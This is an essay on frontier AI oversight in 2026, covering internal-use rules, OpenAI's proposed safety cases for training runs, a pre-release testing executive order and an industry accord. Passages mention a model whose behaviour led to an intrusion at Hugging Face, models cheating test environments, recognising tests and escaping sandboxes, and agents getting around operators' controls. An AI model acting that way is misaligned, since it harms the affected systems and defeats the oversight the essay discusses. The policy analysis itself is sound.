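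A law would have to define when internal use begins, which is hard because a model can pass gradually from an experiment to a tool that everyone relies on. Kwon and Casper suggest considering whether the company depends on the model's work, whether the model has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to verify any of these. A limit on the total inference compute a model may use before its assessment would be easier to check but might be a poor measure of risk. Such a limit suits internal research, because automating a laboratory takes a lot of computation.

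Reports to the government during training would not depend on a starting date, but the Hugging Face case shows that they would depend heavily on the company's judgement. The behaviour emerged in May, the alert came in late June and the attack followed in July. A quarterly summary at the end of June could have warned California in time, but only if OpenAI had described the behaviour as a serious risk. Its staff had just decided to let the evaluation run. Kwon and Casper propose that companies also hand over test data and methods, and report sooner when a model reaches certain capabilities. They consider whistleblower protection essential, since employees may be the only people who know that a report is wrong.

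In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but do not answer to it. They could find out about capability gains for themselves before any release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported the idea, but that the industry had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

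The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion gives some idea of what evaluators can do. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says OpenAI removed no information that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. The heavier redactions in METR's later assessment of Anthropic show that evaluators can learn more than they can tell the public. Kwon and Casper offer nuclear inspectors as a comparison, but those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, while an evaluator invited by a company can only advise it to stop a training run.

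### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying the idea much earlier than release, by requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers cannot fully anticipate.

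The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation would cover. Developers would:

- clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment;
- track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which they would halt the run;
- attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, using copies of the model saved during training;
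- keep tamper-proof records, and monitor agents with a system that can pause a run automatically.

Developers can account for capability gains during training by having saved copies of the model attack the sandbox. Suppose a developer argues that a run is safe because the sandbox holds, but it tests the sandbox with a copy saved in the second week and then trains for six more weeks. By the end, the model may be better at escaping than the tested copy, so the test no longer supports the developer's argument. The developer can repeat the test every week and leave a safety margin for what the model might learn before the next one. The same reasoning applies to a released model, but during training the timetable is shorter and the developer has better information because it controls both the training and the tools.

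The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment, so they would not by themselves govern a finished model that staff use for research. OpenAI also did not propose giving a government the final decision. In September, it had said that its separate plan for international technical standards was not a licensing system and would not require checks or approval before release. Each country would decide whether to write the standards into law.

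By December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing shared limits on capability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. They did not settle who would enforce the limits. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Regulators who relied on perplexity alone would miss much of the capability that post-training adds, so they would have to depend mainly on the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to combine with it.

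### Secrecy, cost and slower research

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep internal models secret. A detailed report could reveal a training method valuable to competitors, and a government office that collected such reports would be an attractive target for spies. Kwon and Casper accept the concern but point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information. Setting up secure facilities and hiring expert staff would take time and money. Disclosing the reports only to a few cleared officials would address much of the concern, but the public would have to rely on those officials.

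OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the amount varies widely between tasks. At equal prices, monitoring $100 million of inference would cost about $20 million. The company also says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many of its tasks had still not moved to the new systems. OpenAI made these estimates itself, just after a serious incident, and the cost may fall as the methods improve. A small laboratory might find the same requirements much harder to meet.

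Strict rules could also delay safety research that needs access to the newest models. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its secured environments first, and a law could encourage the same practice. A ban on internal use until a model had passed every test would go too far, since OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-horizon model only because some employees were using it. Limited use under close monitoring would still let companies find such failures, provided someone is ready to stop the model when an alert arrives.

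OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. This is an argument for a common rule, under which the most careful company would no longer be the only one held back by its caution. It also makes verification more important, because a company that pauses for a month can fall behind a competitor that reports the same safeguards and keeps training, and without outside access nobody could tell whether the competitor's report was true.

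## The return of testing before release in 2026

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, the US government already had a process for examining frontier models before release. For most of the previous two years, policy had moved away from such examination. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the states then wrote laws based on disclosure. One model did much to bring about the new federal order, which PPC Land calls a full circle completed in 17 months.

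### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. It gave organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before this model, or another like it, became widely available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

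Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's own researchers were more worried about its ability to exploit such flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that it could turn vulnerabilities into exploit primitives, the building blocks of an attack, and combine these into a complete attack. They call this a step-change over earlier frontier models and one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

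Anthropic's model gained its security skills from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, without being trained on security tasks. This is plausible, because understanding why a program fails helps a person repair it or attack it. The explanation doesn't establish how much of the gain came from pre-training and how much from post-training.

Few people following the field could have been surprised that hacking ability had risen, but the size of the increase was less expected. The UK's AI Security Institute had tracked this ability since 2023, when it began with simple chat-based tests, and it described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model substantially exceeded the institute's fitted trend, and Anthropic's system card describes a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

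Mythos Preview was therefore a moderate capability surprise. Nobody had aimed for the dangerous skill, and it grew faster than the trend implied, but everyone had expected it to grow. As advocates had feared in 2023, the surprise came with a new model rather than from improvements to an old one. The developer's tests found the skill before general release, as advocates had argued good tests could.

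### The executive order of 2 June

The model's release strengthened the position of officials who wanted the government to see such systems early. According to a House Republican Policy Committee summary, the order responds to concern that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* also mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and describes months of debate between officials focused on national security and others who opposed regulation.

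Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft called for access 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed it less than two weeks later, after officials had cut the 90 days to 30.

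Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
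3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day window in the order ends when other partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as ending at public release. If partners then use the model for two months before its public release, the government will have had it for up to three months by then.

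Every step is voluntary. The order also rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It includes no instructions for officials who find something alarming and gives them no power to delay a release. But the bar on licensing applies only to that section, and officials kept whatever powers other laws gave them.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those powers. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two newer models the company had released days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter used export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The company understood that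 the government believed it knew of a way to bypass the models' protections. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

This episode is closer to the revised capability-surprise argument than the order is. Somebody discovered a weakness after release, and the government then responded with a power unrelated to testing. The response worked because the models ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, whereas such a letter could not have recalled published weights.

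### What the agencies produced

The deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details.

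The public knows about the framework mainly through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either of these criteria. Various officials take part in a review, so no single office is responsible. Companies have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access during the 30 days.

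The limit on employees is unusual, because few American rules restrict what a company does with its own model before release. It may have little effect in practice, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and staff may have been using a model for months by then. A near-final model is still the right choice for testing, because late changes can alter the results. The success rate on hard hacking challenges roughly tripled between a near-final version of o1-preview and the final one.

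Google has given the clearest public sign of taking part. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company was also voluntarily giving the US government early access. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google had trained Argon specifically for cyber defence, unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, so its hacking skill was deliberate. The other companies attended the August meeting, but that does not show that they have submitted models. Since the benchmark and the threshold are secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether Argon crossed the threshold or Google simply offered it.

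In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices on a related subject, handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes advice on detecting agents that get around their operators' controls, stopping the behaviour, confirming containment before work resumes and notifying the government. After the Hugging Face intrusion, this guidance was probably more urgent than another benchmark.

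### Capability in place of compute

The order's trigger is the first in American federal policy to depend on what a model can do and not on how many operations went into training it. Biden's order had described dangerous capabilities in its definition, but its reporting duty relied on an operation count. The table compares the new trigger, as Axios describes it, with a threshold of 10^25 operations used alone. (EU law adds a power to designate models below that figure.)

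| Model | Threshold of 10^25 operations | The order's cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 operations, closed, strong at hacking when it reasons for longer | Misses it | Can cover it, if the developer submits it |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, closed, weak at hacking | Covers it | Leaves it alone |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, strong at hacking, public weights | Covers it | Excludes it |
| 3 × 10^24 operations, closed, fails to reach the benchmark's threshold, then gets a much better scaffold | Misses it | Misses it, unless the developer returns |

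A benchmark handles well the problem that Ball raised about o1-mini and Ord raised about inference compute. It measures a skill regardless of whether pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation produced it, so nobody has to settle which operations to count. It also excludes large models that pose little danger in the area tested.

A developer can estimate its training compute months ahead, but it cannot know a model's benchmark score until the model can be tested. If the benchmark is secret, the developer may not know the score even after testing. The score also depends on the scaffold and the token budget, so the threshold needs a safety buffer. The NSA may have included one, but outsiders cannot check.

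Benchmarks also stop being useful once models can pass them. The UK institute's hardest simulated network took five months to build and proved too easy the first time it was used. Thirty days is long enough for a skilled team to improve the scaffold and run an existing test many times, but too short to build a new test if the model passes all the existing ones.

The trigger covers only cyber capability, although Anderljung and colleagues' first example of a severe danger was help with a biological weapon. Government scientists are also working on other subjects, including chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark from Scale AI and the federal testing centre at NIST. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate,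 and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dual-use.

A chemistry benchmark score would be difficult to turn into a legal trigger. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly might help a novice a great deal or hardly at all, and finding out would require studying novices. A cyber benchmark can measure something close to the harm itself, because an exploit either works or fails.

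The largest remaining gap is that the order does not require a developer to seek another review if a model becomes more capable after release. For example, a model could fall just short of the threshold in a March review, reach the public in May and get a much better scaffold in June. A conscientious company could treat the improved version as a new model under development and request another review, but it would first have to notice the improvement.

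A review of the first release of Mythos Preview would have been out of date within weeks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later checkpoint completed the simulated attack Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Mandatory testing and the bills in Congress

OpenAI proposed firmer rules the day after Trump signed the order. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks for a national framework based on the state laws, along with a broader plan for resilience. It would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, the main federal institution for frontier safety. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) explains that the proposal would require federal evaluation of the most capable models before release but would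 not let regulators decide whether a company could deploy them.

In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says that federal testing should shift the emphasis from accountability after harm occurs to preventing it. An evaluator who cannot stop a release can only partly prevent harm. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts the plan with one in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails.

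Compulsory testing would still be of some use if the government could not block a release. It would give officials the kind of results that California's legislators lacked on o1 when they voted on SB 1047. Officials could then warn the operators of vulnerable systems, press the company to wait, or use another power, as they did in June. Testing would not ensure that they acted consistently.

In September OpenAI went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, with requirements triggered by a model's capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluation gates. It notes that this is close to the system the EU had just agreed to scale back. The EU already required risk assessments before release.

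The main proposal in the House was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Khan (2026) mentions alongside OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi says that the draft is 269 pages long and that early debate was mostly about how far it would override state laws. Trahan separately called for compulsory safety frameworks and outside audits. She also wanted the government to accredit private organisations that would work inside the laboratories and call in enforcers when a company fell short. These organisations would scrutinise a model throughout its life, which a review before release cannot do.

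The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is stricter, because it would forbid companies to deploy a model externally without complying. Mandatory federal testing was still only a proposal when OpenAI made its appeal in September. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need a new sponsor to start again. In October, the Federation of American Scientists was still looking for ways to strengthen the executive order, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

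### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. (Trump told agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

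Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and has an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator also examines the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These are lifecycle duties, though they are not legally binding. A company that honours them will notice capability gains that arrive after release, which it could miss if it took part only in the 30-day review. But the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a standard that suit it, at least until the companies agree on shared ones at the regular meetings they have promised.

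Late in 2026, the accord was still a set of promises with deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports on a later meeting. The companies agreed to hire external auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for a board committee to have reviewed compliance by then. The first evidence of whether the accord changes anything will therefore come in 2027.

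### Leverage, secrecy and delay

Several objections to the order concern who runs the tests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use their influence over early access as a weapon against companies that had clashed with them. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic had already clashed with the government. Shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The June export-control letter then showed how quickly officials could take a product off the market.

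Supporters can point to the order's voluntary design and its explicit bar on licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form with mandatory implications. Although the bar on licensing protects a company from a formal refusal, a company that declines the review still has to consider how officials will treat it the next time it needs a contract or an export decision.

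Secrecy makes the problem worse. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that federal agencies were sued in early September amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. A week later the White House still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, gives a good reason to keep test questions secret: models learn widely distributed tests, so a published test soon loses its value. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing partners or the procedure for disputing a decision.

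Dean Ball was more sympathetic but raised a related objection to classified testing, which he argued increased the risk of a permit system that nobody had voted for. He thought OpenAI's plan was reasonable because a civilian agency would test models in mostly unclassified ways, which he saw as the way to stop testing from becoming licensing. thezvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that when the order looked dead in May, Ball and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had agreed that its design was probably worse than nothing. Ball's view fits his earlier worry about political pressure on regulators. He still wanted a federal law on frontier development that would override state laws.

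The process may also favour large companies. Companies at the August meeting know the rules, while Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that everyone else has to guess. A small laboratory that reaches the frontier next year will have had less time to prepare secure facilities and access logs. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A hospital software company with early access to a model like Mythos Preview has an advantage over a competitor without it, because it can repair its product before attackers get anything similar.

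There are partial answers to this objection. Companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework and avoid its costs. Access to the most advanced systems can also widen. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, but these are the companies that critics say it favours.

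Objections about delay led the administration to shorten the order's testing window from 90 days to 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer window would slow product releases. For a company that replaces its best model every four months, 90 days would have taken up three quarters of the time between releases, while 30 days takes up a quarter. The actual delay may be shorter, because a company can prepare its launch while officials test a near-final model. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year."
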